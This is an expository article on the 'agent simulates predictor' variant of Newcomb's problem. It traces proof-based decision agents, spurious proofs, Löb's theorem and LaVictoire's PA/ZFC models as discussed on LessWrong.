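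Readers of the post worked out why A finds no such proof. Let x be the act that A returns and y the other act. If the search found two different payoffs for y, together they would imply that A does not return y. From this, A could prove any payoff for y, including one higher than the best payoff for x. But then A would have returned y, not x. So if the proof system is sound (it proves only true statements) and the length limit allows these combined proofs, A finds exactly one payoff for each act, the one that comes from substitution.

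One reader then asked why A couldn't follow this argument itself, conclude that it won't return 2, and then prove nonsense about returning 2. The argument assumes that A's proof system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so A can't complete the argument. A can compare the two acts only because it can't rule either out.

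Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, took up this kind of control in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). The program U has no parameter for the agent A to set, and its code determines its output. A controls that output only in the sense that A can deduce how it depends on what A returns. Dai's logical consequences also apply here, because U can call other programs that A can prove equivalent to A. ASP is harder because its predictor is not equivalent to the agent, and the agent can run the predictor.

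### ASP as three programs

Slepnev's post on ASP, of 19 May 2011, was a sample of what a small mailing list on decision theory was working on. His formal version needs only one change to U. The first line now calls a separate program, Ω, for the forecast:

```
U():
    if Ω() = 2, opaque = 0; otherwise opaque = 1,000,000
    if A() = 2, return opaque + 1,000; otherwise return opaque
```

Ω searches all proofs up to length N for a proof of what A returns, instead of running A, and fills the box or leaves it empty accordingly. A works as before, but it searches proofs up to a much greater length K. The number of steps in Ω's search grows exponentially with N, and K is large enough for A to prove the result of that search by writing out every step.

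Ω makes up for its lack of computing power by having an axiom that A's proof system is consistent, which A cannot prove.

With these definitions, Drescher's informal argument becomes a proof:

1. A can prove what Ω returns by writing out Ω's run. Call the resulting contents of the opaque box X, which is either $0 or $1,000,000.
2. A therefore proves "if A() = 1, then U() = X" and "if A() = 2, then U() = X + 1,000".
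3. A could still return 1 only if it had also proved that one-boxing pays at least X + 1,000. That theorem contradicts the one in step 2 unless A doesn't one-box, so the two together prove that A does not return 1.
4. But if A did return 1, its proof system could also prove that it returns 1, by writing out A's run. The system would then be inconsistent.
5. So if A's proof system is consistent, A returns 2.

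These steps don't require knowing X or running A, so Ω can follow them in a short proof, with its extra axiom supplying the condition in step 5. Ω concludes that A two-boxes, so it leaves the box empty. A finds that X is $0, proves that one-boxing pays $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000, and returns 2.

In ordinary Newcomb, replacing A() with 1 changes both lines of U, so the result includes the million. In ASP, the same substitution changes only the second line, because the first line contains Ω(), which A has already computed.

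One reader objected that Ω's extra axiom was an unfair advantage. A can't have a matching axiom saying that Ω's proof system is consistent, because two systems that each assert the other's consistency are both inconsistent. Each could use the other's axiom to prove its own consistency, which no consistent system can do, by Gödel's theorem. The reader added that without its extra axiom, Ω couldn't prove what A does. Slepnev wrote in the same discussion that arguing over a problem's assumptions is unproductive, and that people learn more by working out what follows from them. He said he had been slow to understand Newcomb's problem because he had kept rejecting its premises.

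A commenter on *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* (2015), a later post about a closely related model, put the worry about trust differently. A does not know that Ω's proof system is consistent, so one could argue that A is right to two-box, since as far as A can tell, Ω's forecast is just the output of some program. The commenter was still uneasy that A proves "if I one-box, I get $0" but not "if I one-box, I get $1,000,000". If A proved both or neither, it would at least treat the two conditionals alike.

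### When the predictor finds no proof

Another reader noticed that Slepnev hadn't said what Ω does if its search ends without a proof either way. This can't happen in his own model, because he also specified A, and Ω always finds the proof that A two-boxes. But anyone who proposes a different agent needs to know what Ω would do. Slepnev guessed that Ω should leave the opaque box empty in that case.

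Suppose Ω instead filled the box whenever it failed to find a proof, and A's reasoning were too complicated for Ω to prove anything about. A would simulate Ω, learn that the box was full, take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. Agents would then gain by being hard to predict, which is the opposite of what Drescher intended.

One reader suggested removing the ambiguity by having Ω search only for a proof that A one-boxes and fill the box if and only if it finds one. The reader modelled this on programs for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperate exactly when they can prove that their opponent will cooperate with them. Two such programs cooperate with each other.

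Slepnev thought that A would two-box against this predictor too. If A computed that the opaque box was full, it would still take both boxes, so a sound Ω can't prove that A one-boxes. Ω therefore leaves the box empty, and A gets $1,000. Slepnev replied that to get the same result as the prisoner's-dilemma programs, A would also have to search for proofs on one side only, instead of proving a payoff for every act and comparing them.

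The same reader had drawn ASP as a game tree in which the agent moves after Ω's forecast and can respond differently to each forecast. The tree doesn't specify what Ω forecasts about an agent that always does the opposite of the forecast. Let y be the probability that Ω forecasts one-boxing for such an agent. The agent gets $1,001,000 with probability y and nothing otherwise, so its policy beats always one-boxing only if y exceeds 1000/1001, or about 99.9%. For any lower y, the best policy is to always one-box.

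Slepnev was not satisfied, because the diagram assumes that the forecast varies with the agent's policy. He held that a theory had to deal directly with the agent's uncertainty about mathematical facts. The reader agreed that a diagram determines the best strategy only once there is a theory of how to draw it.

### Spurious proofs

In ASP, the statement "If A one-boxes, it gets $0" is true only because A doesn't one-box. LessWrong writers call a valid proof of such a misleading conditional a spurious proof. Proof-based agents can find spurious proofs even without a weak predictor.

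Vladimir Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) gives an example from ordinary Newcomb. A contrived proof system lists "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000" before anything else. An agent that acts on the first payoff it finds for each act will two-box. Because it never returns 1, the first statement is true. The agent gets $999,000 less than it would have by one-boxing, even though the proof system has proved nothing false.

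An agent that searches every proof up to a generous length avoids this, by the argument about x and y above. But *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) points out that the length limit is an arbitrary constant in the agent's code, which one can't derive from U alone. An agent that instead searches without a limit and stops once it has proved a payoff for each act may stop at a spurious one. Nobody could say exactly what distinguishes the spurious conditionals from the serious ones, since both are true.

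In March 2012 Slepnev built a case in which an agent is certain to fall for a spurious proof. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, the payoff is 5 if the agent, A, returns 1 and 10 otherwise, so A should not return 1. A checks a proof supplied by another program, Q, rather than searching for proofs itself. If the proof is valid, and shows that some act a yields u and that not doing a yields no more than u, A does a.

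Q searches for a proof of the statement X: "if A returns 1, the payoff is 5, and if A does not return 1, the payoff is at most 5." Suppose X has a proof. Q will find it and give it to A, and A will check it and return 1. The payoff is then 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is also true, even though returning 2 would give a payoff of 10, because its "if" clause is false.

This reasoning shows that if X is provable, then X is true, and the proof system can carry out the same reasoning. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if X is provable, then X" also proves X. So X is provable, Q finds the proof, and A returns 1 and gets 5 instead of 10, even though it made no mistake in checking the proof.

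The difficulty remains when the agent uses probabilities. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post considered an agent that uses a subroutine to estimate how likely each conditional is, much as UDT uses M. In an example where the payoff is 1,000 if A returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2, the subroutine assigns 99% probability to both "if A() = 1, then U() = 1" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 5". The agent returns 2, and both statements turn out to be true. Checking whether the statements the subroutine rates as likely are true would therefore reveal no error.

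### The diagonal step

Nesov's remedy comes from the proof that no program can solve the halting problem. No program can predict, for every program, whether it halts, because one could write a program that asks the predictor about itself and then does the opposite. An agent can use the same trick on predictors that do exist, including its own proof search, if it has enough computing power to work out their conclusions.

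The agent begins with a guard period, when it searches for proofs for a set number of steps. If it finds a proof that it will not do a, it immediately does a. That would make the proof's conclusion false, so if the proof system is sound, the agent never finds such a proof during the guard period. The agent therefore never has to act on this rule, but the rule guarantees that it will not find out its own decision during that period. Nesov calls this the diagonal step.

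The guard period also has to be long enough to keep out spurious conditionals. Suppose the intended proofs about the two acts are each at most L long. If there were also a proof, no longer than L, that one-boxing pays $0, combining it with the intended proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 would give a proof, slightly more than 2L long, that the agent does not one-box. If the guard period covers proofs of that length, the agent would find this proof and one-box, making the proof's conclusion false. A sound system proves nothing false, so there is no such spurious proof, and the agent acts on the intended ones.

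A reader objected that the guard period might never catch up with L. The length of the guard period is part of the agent's code, so increasing it changes the agent and may lengthen the proofs about the agent. Nesov conceded that this could happen in some designs. His method needs an upper bound on L that still holds after one has chosen the guard period. The Newcomb example has such a bound because the intended proofs don't mention A's code.

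Later that month, Slepnev published an agent that sets its own guard period:

1. It searches until it has proved some payoff for every act, and notes the length L of the longest of these proofs.
2. It then searches all proofs shorter than 10^L for one showing that it does not do some act a. If it finds one, it does a.
3. Otherwise it takes the act with the highest payoff from the first stage.

This agent relies on the first payoff it finds for each act, and the second stage ensures that no conflicting payoff has a proof of similar length. A reader asked why the agent needed such a large margin when L + 1 might be enough. Slepnev agreed that a small margin would probably work in practice but said a large one made it easier to prove things about the agent. The agent fails on problems where a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the intended one. Slepnev expected that somebody could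 construct such problems but hadn't found any.

A third design does not depend on proof length. It uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines in one step whether a given program ever halts. An agent can use the oracle to find out whether a statement has a proof of any length, by asking about a program that searches for a proof and halts if it finds one. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* does this and returns whichever act its proof system proves to be optimal, if there is one. No computer could run this agent, but it shows what a proof-based agent would do if finding proofs took no time.

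None of these designs is enough to solve ASP. The diagonal step keeps the agent from proving what it will do. In ASP, the agent concludes "if I one-box, I get $0" without such a proof, by computing Ω's output and finding the box empty. It cannot then prove that it two-boxes, because that would require trusting Ω's proof system, so there is no proof for the diagonal step to block.

### Keeping the forecast open

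In March 2012 Nesov suggested applying the diagonal step to the predictor's output as well. He first specified that the predictor, Ω, tries to prove that the agent one-boxes and predicts two-boxing if it finds no proof. A prediction of one-boxing therefore guarantees that the agent one-boxes.

Under a corresponding rule, the agent two-boxes if it discovers during its guard period that Ω forecasts one-boxing. This would make a guaranteed forecast false, so the agent cannot make the discovery in that time. It has not ruled out either forecast, and its two acts can still appear to have different results.

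The agent also needs a positive reason to one-box: a proof that if it one-boxes, Ω forecasts one-boxing. Nesov compared this with the prisoner's dilemma, where two programs can cooperate even though neither can prove what the other will do. Each only needs to prove that if it cooperates, the other does too. The diagonal step is meant to block proof of the unconditional statement while leaving the conditional one provable. Nesov hoped that such an agent would also be simple enough for Ω to predict.

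Slepnev asked, "Then won't the predictor predict that the agent two-boxes?" Under the rule, the agent two-boxes when it learns of a favourable forecast, and this same behaviour led the predictor to leave the box empty in Slepnev's own model. Nesov answered that Ω was supposed to forecast one-boxing, and that the agent was only supposed not to find this out within the guard period.

Wei Dai said that neither he nor Slepnev understood the answer. If Ω predicts one-boxing, writing out its run proves this, and the proof is about as long as the run. An agent that checks every proof up to a large enough length must find it. Dai couldn't see how the diagonal step would keep the agent from finding this proof, except by changing what Ω outputs.

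Nesov then clarified that the agent does not use enough steps to simulate Ω, because it finds the conditional proof early, acts on it and stops. The guard period is very short compared with the time the agent could take, and a predictor with little computing power may be able to reason about such a short decision procedure. Nesov's agent thus voluntarily gives up most of its advantage over the predictor, a large change from Slepnev's agent, which used its whole allowance of proofs before choosing.

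Dai raised another objection, which he called "potentially show-stopping". Nesov had told the agent to protect Ω's forecast, but an agent given only the code of U would have to work out for itself which parts of the world to protect. Nesov replied that he was collecting uses of a trick and had not proposed a complete algorithm. He speculated that an agent might try to make all sorts of facts unpredictable to itself, as long as it could still predict them after assuming what it would do. He thought this combination might even be what it means to control an event.

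His list of open problems began with formalising the analysis of ASP and proving that the agent and the predictor both one-box. Slepnev thought the idea might someday lead to a good solution but did not know how to formalise it in general.

The missing proof has to establish something about the particular agent, because the key conditional, "If I one-box, Ω forecasts one-boxing", is not true of every agent. Ω is limited to proofs of length N. If an agent one-boxes after a deliberation so long and tangled that Ω can't prove what it will do, Ω forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets nothing. The conditional holds only for an agent whose one-boxing has a short proof, and the agent has to show that its own one-boxing has one before it has finished deciding.

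Worse, the diagonal step may rule out such a proof. A reader made this point about Slepnev's self-adjusting agent. Suppose Ω has a proof of length N that the agent one-boxes. The agent can find the same proof and conclude that it does not two-box. If it reaches this conclusion within the guard period, the diagonal step makes it two-box, and Ω has proved something false. So a sound Ω has no short proof of one-boxing. Slepnev answered that Ω had the stronger proof system in his model, so a fact might have a short proof for Ω and only a very long one for the agent. The reader replied that the agent would still have to prove that one-boxing pays the million, which seemed to require proving its own system consistent. Slepnev did not dispute that this agent fails in ASP, and he suggested looking for an agent that searches for proofs of a different kind of statement.

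Another contributor tried to do that. His agent would look for calls within U that provably return the same value as itself, replace them all with a variable, and choose the value that gives the highest payoff. If it could show that Ω's output equals its own, the forecast would again vary with the act. Slepnev recognised a scheme he had once proposed, in which the agent looks for any function U′ such that U() provably equals U′(A()) and then picks the best input to U′. Many functions meet this condition, and one of them may be "return 1,000 whatever the input". If the agent finds that one first, it sees no difference between its acts and two-boxes, and the payoff is then indeed $1,000. Spurious functions can therefore mislead the agent as spurious proofs could, even in ordinary Newcomb.

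### A predictor with a time limit

Slepnev made more progress in 2012 with a simpler relative of ASP, for which he gave Dai much of the credit. In the limited predictor problem, Ω proves nothing. It runs A for N steps and copies the answer. If A hasn't finished by then, Ω assumes that A will two-box. The payoff now depends openly on how long A takes:

| | A finishes within N steps | A takes longer |
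|---|---|---|
| A one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| A two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A program that just returns 1 wins, but Slepnev wanted a general agent that receives the code of U, works out what kind of problem it is in and chooses well. He allowed it enough time to read the problem, so failures at very small values of N didn't count against it.

The agent with a halting oracle solves the problem. It leaves all the difficult computation to the oracle, which answers in one step, so the agent's own running time has a provable bound. If N is above that bound, and Ω can run the agent's code including its calls to the oracle, then Ω provably predicts the agent correctly. The oracle confirms that one-boxing pays the million, and the agent one-boxes. But this solution avoids the time limit by counting each oracle answer as a single step, so it doesn't help an ordinary program, which has no oracle.

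For ordinary programs, Slepnev had begun by trying to write an agent that would succeed for every N above some bound. He found that an exhaustive search for proofs can't do this. Let N be a large, algorithmically random number, which means that no program much shorter than N's own binary digits can print it. Then:

1. Ω's code has to contain N, so it is longer than log N bits (taking logarithms to base 2).
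2. A proof about U has to state which program it is about, so it must quote U's code, including Ω's. The proof is therefore also longer than log N bits.
3. The number of candidate proofs doubles with each extra bit. Going through all the candidates up to a length of more than log N bits takes more than 2^(log N) steps, and 2^(log N) is N.

Ω stops tracking A's computation before A finds the proof it needs. If N is about a billion, writing it takes 30 binary digits. There are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, strings of 30 bits, and the real proof would be much longer. Raising N doesn't help, because the number of candidate proofs rises with it.

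The argument applies only to agents that look for proofs by going through every string in order, not to agents that use a quick rule of thumb or a cleverer search. It also depends on N being random, since some enormous numbers, such as towers of exponents, can be defined in a few symbols. A proof that uses such a definition may be short compared with the time that Ω allows.

For those cases, Slepnev adapted his self-adjusting agent by giving it a bound on its own running time. Let g(L) be an upper bound on how long the whole procedure takes if the first stage ends with proofs of length L. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A() = a and A finishes within g(L) steps, then U() = u". It then checks for spurious proofs as before and takes the best act. When it finishes within g(L) steps, both parts of the "if" clause are true for the act it took.

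The agent gets the million whenever N is larger than g(L), where L is the length of the intended proof. The second stage covers all proofs shorter than 10^L, and the time to search them grows exponentially with their length, so g(L) is doubly exponential in L. If the intended proof had only 100 symbols, the agent would have to check proofs of up to 10^100 symbols. Slepnev's solution therefore works when Ω's code defines N with triple exponentials or an even more compact notation, and nobody could run either program.

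A reader questioned whether the clause about running time was needed, since any proof about U would involve the time limit anyway. Slepnev replied that without the clause the agent might find no suitable proof. "If A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" is true only if A is fast enough, so the agent would first have to prove that A is fast enough while A is still running. Adding speed to the "if" clause lets the agent assume that A is fast enough, just as it assumes its act. Slepnev was not entirely sure of this, but the reader came to think that the proof without the clause was not obviously short.

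The device applies to other problems too. Dai and Yudkowsky had designed their theories for problems in which the payoff depends only on what the agent decides. Slepnev noticed that a program can control other facts about itself just as it controls its output. It can work out how the payoff depends on both its answer and its running time, choose the best combination, and return that answer at that time. A sufficiently clever program could decide to waste time, limit its use of memory or run for an even number of steps. The limited predictor problem needs only the easiest case, because giving the same answer sooner never lowers the payoff.

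An agent's payoff in ASP also depends partly on how it computes. One reader compared ASP with a game that rewards whoever picks an option because it comes first in the alphabet. An agent that compares payoffs can't win that game unless it stops comparing them. The reader found ASP more reasonable, and thought an agent might compare payoffs and still win if its reasoning were short enough for the predictor to follow.

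In the 2011 discussion of ASP, someone asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof longer than N would leave it with only $1,000. The reply was that the existing theory had no way to act on such a result. Finding a long proof did no harm, and the agent lost because it then used the proof. It could have ignored the proof, but it had no rule for when to do so. Slepnev said he would like a theory that did this automatically, and that his own did not.

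His agent for the limited predictor problem comes closer, because it chooses how long to think as well as what to do. This works when the predictor runs the agent's code and waits for an answer. Drescher's predictor never runs the code, so deciding early earns the million only if the predictor can also prove what the agent will decide.

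## Who can prove what about whom: the logical models of 2014–2016

What a predictor can prove about an agent depends on how long it can search and on its axioms. In Slepnev's earlier model of ASP, the agent could search much further than the predictor, but the predictor had an extra axiom, that the agent's proof system was consistent. In 2015 Patrick LaVictoire replaced that axiom with two standard systems of mathematics. He gave one to the agent and the other to the predictor, then swapped them to see how the result changed.

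### Computing power and axioms

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is strong enough for nearly all of mathematics. It proves everything about numbers that PA proves, and more.

More computing time can't make up for missing axioms, or the reverse. PA can't prove the Paris–Harrington statement, a true statement about ways of colouring finite sets, but ZFC can. A program that searches PA's proofs can confirm any single case of the statement by brute force, but it will never prove the general statement, however long it runs. If a calculation takes a trillion steps and has no shortcut, a program limited to short ZFC proofs can't find the result, while a program with only PA's weaker axioms but enough time can write out every step.

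ZFC also proves that PA is sound. Within ZFC, one can construct the set of natural numbers, check that PA's axioms are true of it, and show that PA's rules of inference preserve truth. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defines one proof system as trusting another about a statement if the first proves "if the second system proves this statement, then it is true". In this sense, ZFC trusts PA about every statement of arithmetic.

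PA can prove that "if PA proves a statement, the statement is true" only for statements it can already prove. This follows from Löb's theorem, which also explains Slepnev's self-fulfilling spurious proof. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If PA could prove that any PA proof of the hypothesis would be correct, it could prove the hypothesis even if the hypothesis were false.

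Axiom systems come in many strengths. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), a study of programs that read each other's code, uses a tower of systems that starts from PA. Each level adds the axiom that the level below it is consistent. Slepnev's predictor used a system one such step stronger than his agent's. ZFC is stronger than every system in the tower.

### A lemma about programs that finish

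LaVictoire needed a way to reason in ZFC about a program without running it. His lemma concerns a program A that returns 1 or 2. If ZFC has a proof of length about log N that A finishes within N steps, then it also has a proof of length about log N of the statement "A returns 1 if and only if PA proves that A returns 1."

Half of this follows from the soundness of PA. ZFC proves that everything PA proves is true, so if PA proves that A returns 1, then A returns 1.

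For the other half, suppose A returns 1. Its run is finite, so PA can prove the result by writing out the run, in a number of proof steps proportional to N. ZFC only has to prove that PA could do this, so its own proof can be much shorter. The length of that proof depends on log N, which is roughly the number of digits needed to write down the time limit.

A commenter noted that PA's proof is longer than this suggests if one counts symbols instead of steps. After t steps, the program's memory may hold about t symbols, so a complete record of N steps may take about N² symbols. The lemma still holds because it requires only that the proof exists.

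### An agent that trusts its predictor

The agent's instructions are the same in both of LaVictoire's cases, and so are the predictor's. The predictor, Ω, looks for a proof of what the agent will do and stops at the first one it finds. It fills the opaque box if it proves that the agent one-boxes, and leaves the box empty if it proves that the agent two-boxes or finds no proof.

The agent makes up to four passes through the proofs available to it. In the first pass, it looks for a proof that one of its acts yields $1,001,000. In the later passes, it looks for a proof of $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first act for which it finds such a proof. If all four passes fail, it two-boxes.

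Only the axioms and the search limits differ:

| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's proofs | ZFC, up to length N | PA, any length |
| Predictor's proofs | PA, any length | ZFC, up to length N |
| Agent's act | one-boxes | two-boxes |
| Agent's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

When the agent has ZFC and the predictor has PA, the argument for large enough N runs as follows:

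1. By the lemma, ZFC proves that if the agent one-boxes, PA proves that it does. Ω searches PA's proofs without limit, so it will find that proof and fill the box. ZFC therefore proves, within the agent's limit, that one-boxing yields $1,000,000.
2. Suppose the agent found a proof in its first pass that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. It would two-box, Ω would find a PA proof of this and leave the box empty, and the payoff would be $1,000. ZFC could prove that too, by writing out both runs, so it would contradict itself. A proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000 would lead to a similar contradiction, because the agent would one-box and get $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the first pass finds nothing.
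3. In the second pass, a proof that two-boxing yields $1,000,000 would again lead the agent to two-box and get $1,000. So the agent can find only the proof in step 1, and it one-boxes.
4. The agent's run is finite, so PA proves that it one-boxes. Ω finds the proof and fills the box.

The order of the passes protects the agent from spurious proofs. A spurious proof of a high payoff would make the agent take the act and receive a different payoff. The agent stops before it searches for proofs of a low payoff.

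Step 2 also shows that the agent can't prove within its limit that the box is full. If it could, it would have a proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000.

### An agent that simulates its predictor

Now the agent has PA and no limit on its search, while Ω has ZFC and a limit of N. (A pass through infinitely many proofs never ends, so the agent needs a halting oracle to tell it when a pass would fail.) Ω always finishes, so the lemma applies to Ω instead of the agent:

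1. ZFC proves that Ω forecasts one-boxing if and only if PA proves that it does, and likewise for two-boxing. In other words, the agent can find out the forecast.
2. Suppose Ω forecasts one-boxing. PA then proves that the box is full and that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. The agent can't come across a proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000 first, because it would then one-box and get only $1,000,000, and PA would have proved something false. So the agent two-boxes.
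3. Suppose Ω forecasts two-boxing. PA then proves that the box is empty and that two-boxing yields $1,000. A proof of any higher payoff would make the agent take that act and get less than the proof promised. PA is sound, so there is no such proof, and the agent two-boxes in its third pass.
4. The agent two-boxes whatever Ω forecasts. All of this reasoning is short in ZFC, so Ω finds a proof that the agent two-boxes and leaves the box empty.

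Slepnev remarked that this looked very much like his own model from 2011. LaVictoire agreed, and admitted that he had not read the second half of the post where he found Drescher's description of the problem. LaVictoire's contribution was the comparison with the agent that trusts its predictor.

The two agents choose by the same rule but can prove different things about the forecast. The ZFC agent can prove that the forecast will match its act, because it trusts the PA proofs behind the forecast. It can't prove what the forecast is, so when it considers one-boxing, it assumes the box is full. The PA agent can prove what the forecast is, but not that the forecast will match its act. To prove "if I one-box, Ω forecasts one-boxing", it would need to know that what ZFC proves is true, which PA can't prove. So when it considers one-boxing, it leaves the contents of the box as it has already computed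 them.

LaVictoire's successful agent does not solve Drescher's problem, though, because its predictor can search far longer than it can, much like the superior predictor in the usual Newcomb's problem. The agent does show that a program can earn the million without running its predictor or being run by it, as long as the program can prove that the predictor's method works.

### The same result without proof limits

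Both cases combine a limited search on one side with an unlimited one on the other, so the argument depends on estimates of how long various proofs are. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* had earlier described the same problem in proofs about programs that refer to each other, which are "difficult and untidy" because of such limits. LaVictoire's follow-up, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, replaced the limits with oracles of two different strengths.

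An ordinary halting oracle can settle any claim that every number n has some property, provided a program can check each n in finite time. It does this by determining whether a program that searches for a counterexample ever halts. Logicians call such claims Π1 statements. "PA is consistent" is one, since it means that no number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction.

LaVictoire defined PA+Π1 as PA with every true Π1 statement added as an axiom. One can think of it as PA with access to a halting oracle. Deciding whether PA+Π1 proves a given statement requires a second-level oracle, which solves the halting problem for programs that can themselves use a halting oracle.

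The new lemma is that for any statement φ built from Π1 statements with "and", "or" and "not", ZFC proves "φ is true if and only if PA+Π1 proves φ". The right-to-left direction again follows from the soundness of PA+Π1, which ZFC proves.

To prove the left-to-right direction, we write φ as a list of alternatives, each joining some Π1 statements with the negations of others. If φ is true, at least one alternative is true. Its Π1 statements are then true, so they are axioms of PA+Π1. Each negated statement has a counterexample, and PA can prove the negation by checking that counterexample. So PA+Π1 proves the alternative, and therefore φ.

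The lemma covers the acts of an agent that consults a halting oracle about ZFC. Such an agent chooses its act based on which proofs exist. "ZFC doesn't prove this" is a Π1 statement because it means that no number encodes a proof, and "ZFC proves this" is its negation. "The agent one-boxes" is therefore a combination of Π1 statements.

The two cases then have the same outcomes as before. An agent with a halting oracle for ZFC one-boxes and gets the million from a predictor with a second-level oracle for PA+Π1. If they swap oracles, the agent two-boxes and finds the box empty.

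This model needs no "sufficiently large N" and no estimate of the length of any proof. It also rules out the possibility that the agent loses only because of how the limits were chosen, which one might have suspected of the earlier models. But it is less realistic, since no computer could run either party. LaVictoire regarded this as a trade between realistic examples and manageable proofs, and he noted that a version with two limited searches, one much longer than the other, also exists. He suggested that PA with added axioms asserting its own soundness could replace ZFC, although one would then have to show that this system also proves PA+Π1 sound.

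### Is the simulating agent right to take both boxes?

The commenter had a serious point in suggesting that the PA agent might be right to two-box because it doesn't know that the predictor's system is consistent. If ZFC contained a contradiction, it could prove anything, including both "the agent one-boxes" and "the agent two-boxes". Ω would then act on whichever proof came first in its list, regardless of what the agent does. PA can't rule this out, so for all the agent can prove, the forecast is unrelated to its choice, and nobody recommends one-boxing in that case.

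The commenter's own misgiving, that the agent proves only that one-boxing yields $0, partly answers this. The agent reaches that result by holding the computed forecast fixed while supposing a different act. Anyone who favours one-boxing disputes that step, and not knowing whether ZFC is consistent doesn't justify it.

One can also test the objection by removing the ignorance, giving the simulating agent sound axioms that let it trust ZFC while keeping its search unlimited. If Ω had a proof that the agent one-boxes, the agent would compute that the box was full and two-box, so ZFC would have proved something false. If Ω had a proof that the agent two-boxes, the agent would find the proof, trust it and conclude that it doesn't one-box. It could then prove anything about what one-boxing yields, including that it yields $1,001,000, and would therefore one-box. ZFC would again have proved something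 false. A sound Ω therefore finds neither proof and leaves the box empty. The agent computes this, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

So trusting the predictor's axioms isn't enough for an agent that can also compute the forecast. In LaVictoire's successful case, the agent trusts the predictor's proofs and can't work out the forecast before it acts. The consistency objection may excuse the PA agent's two-boxing, but it doesn't show what a better-informed agent should do differently.

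### Degrees of trust

LaVictoire's agents either trust a proof system about a statement or don't. In 2016 Alex Mennen, another LessWrong writer, proposed an agent that could trust its predictor's axioms to some degree. It relies on a procedure for handling logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one hasn't yet computed. The procedure assigns probabilities to mathematical statements the agent can't settle, including the consistency of the predictor's axioms. (The logical inductor, an algorithm that produces such probabilities, appeared the same year.) The agent then compares its expected payoffs conditional on one-boxing and on two-boxing.

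Probabilities may get around the limits on proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers an algorithm that makes estimates from arguments that fall short of proof, and finds it plausible that such an algorithm could trust itself, since Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to it. The algorithm might even become almost certain that ZFC is consistent. For each finite set of its axioms, ZFC proves that the set is consistent, so an algorithm that accepted ZFC and trusted itself could be almost sure of each set's consistency. There are only countably many of these sets, so it could be almost sure that all of them are consistent, and any contradiction in ZFC would have to follow from one of them.

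Mennen's agent doesn't need to be nearly so confident. Suppose it hasn't computed the forecast, and it expects a predictor with consistent axioms to be right. Let i be its probability that the axioms are inconsistent, and assume for now that i is the same whichever act it considers. If an inconsistent predictor would fill the box, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000i. If an inconsistent predictor would leave the box empty, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000(1 − i) and two-boxing is worth $1,000. In both cases, one-boxing is better as long as i is below 99.9%.

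But i may differ between the two acts. A commenter suspected that the agent might treat its own two-boxing as evidence that the predictor's axioms were inconsistent, and asked whether Mennen could prove that the agent would still choose correctly. Mennen had no such proof. He had mentioned the possibility in his write-up, for a predictor with both stronger axioms and more computing power, and now thought it more serious than he had at first.

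The discussion described how the agent could go wrong. Suppose a predictor with inconsistent axioms would fill the box. The agent considers what could lead it to two-box. One explanation is that it has made a stupid mistake. It can't rule this out entirely, for the reasons behind Löb's theorem, but it can consider it extremely unlikely. The other explanation is that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent, in which case the box is full and two-boxing is sensible. If the second explanation is much more likely, the agent expects close to $1,001,000 from two-boxing and at most $1,000,000 from one-boxing, so it two-boxes.

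The agent's choice depends on how likely it thinks it is to two-box by mistake. Suppose it thinks there is a one in a million chance that the axioms are inconsistent, and that it would certainly two-box if they were. If it thinks it has a one in a thousand chance of two-boxing by mistake against a consistent predictor, the probability of inconsistency given two-boxing is only about 0.1%, so two-boxing is worth about $2,000 and the agent one-boxes. But if it puts that chance below about one in a billion, the probability of inconsistency given two-boxing rises above 99.9%, and two-boxing looks better.

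This error differs from a spurious proof, which is valid, because here the agent's estimate is wrong. The agent wrongly trusts itself not to make a costly mistake. The axioms are consistent, and the predictor foresees that the agent will reason its way into two-boxing, so the agent gets $1,000.

If the predictor left the box empty when its axioms were inconsistent, the agent would no longer be tempted to two-box for $1,001,000, but a similar problem could arise with one-boxing. The agent might correctly believe that the axioms were consistent and also believe that they would have to be inconsistent if it one-boxed. It would then expect the box to be empty if it one-boxed, so it would take both boxes. Since it would never one-box, nothing would correct that belief.

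Mennen concluded that his agent would behave reasonably only if it didn't trust itself too much. He thought this would have terrible consequences when an agent makes several decisions in sequence. An agent that saves money today for a purchase next year has to expect that it won't waste the money in between, and one that distrusted its later choices would avoid good plans that depend on them. Agents that reason by logic alone also have trouble with self-trust. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that a standard logic of belief becomes inconsistent if one adds both Löb's theorem and the axiom that the agent's beliefs are consistent. It looks for logics in which one can't derive Löb's theorem.

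Mennen would have preferred to replace the conditional expectations, which treat the agent's act as evidence, with something based on what would happen if the agent acted differently, but he had no coherent way to define this.

His proposal also had trouble with Drescher's two modified versions of ASP, in which the agent can't avoid simulating the predictor. In one, the agent has to submit a complete simulation along with its choice of boxes. Mennen suggested that it could divide its output into parts and decide on each part separately. It would need a rule of thumb for dividing up its output and its computing time, and it would have to settle both divisions early enough for the predictor to follow. It might also have to prove that its simulation would be correct, which again raises the problem of self-trust, though Mennen thought it could leave the simulation to a subroutine that was easier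 to reason about. In the other version, the simulation is the key that decrypts the rules of the game, and he had no good answer for it.

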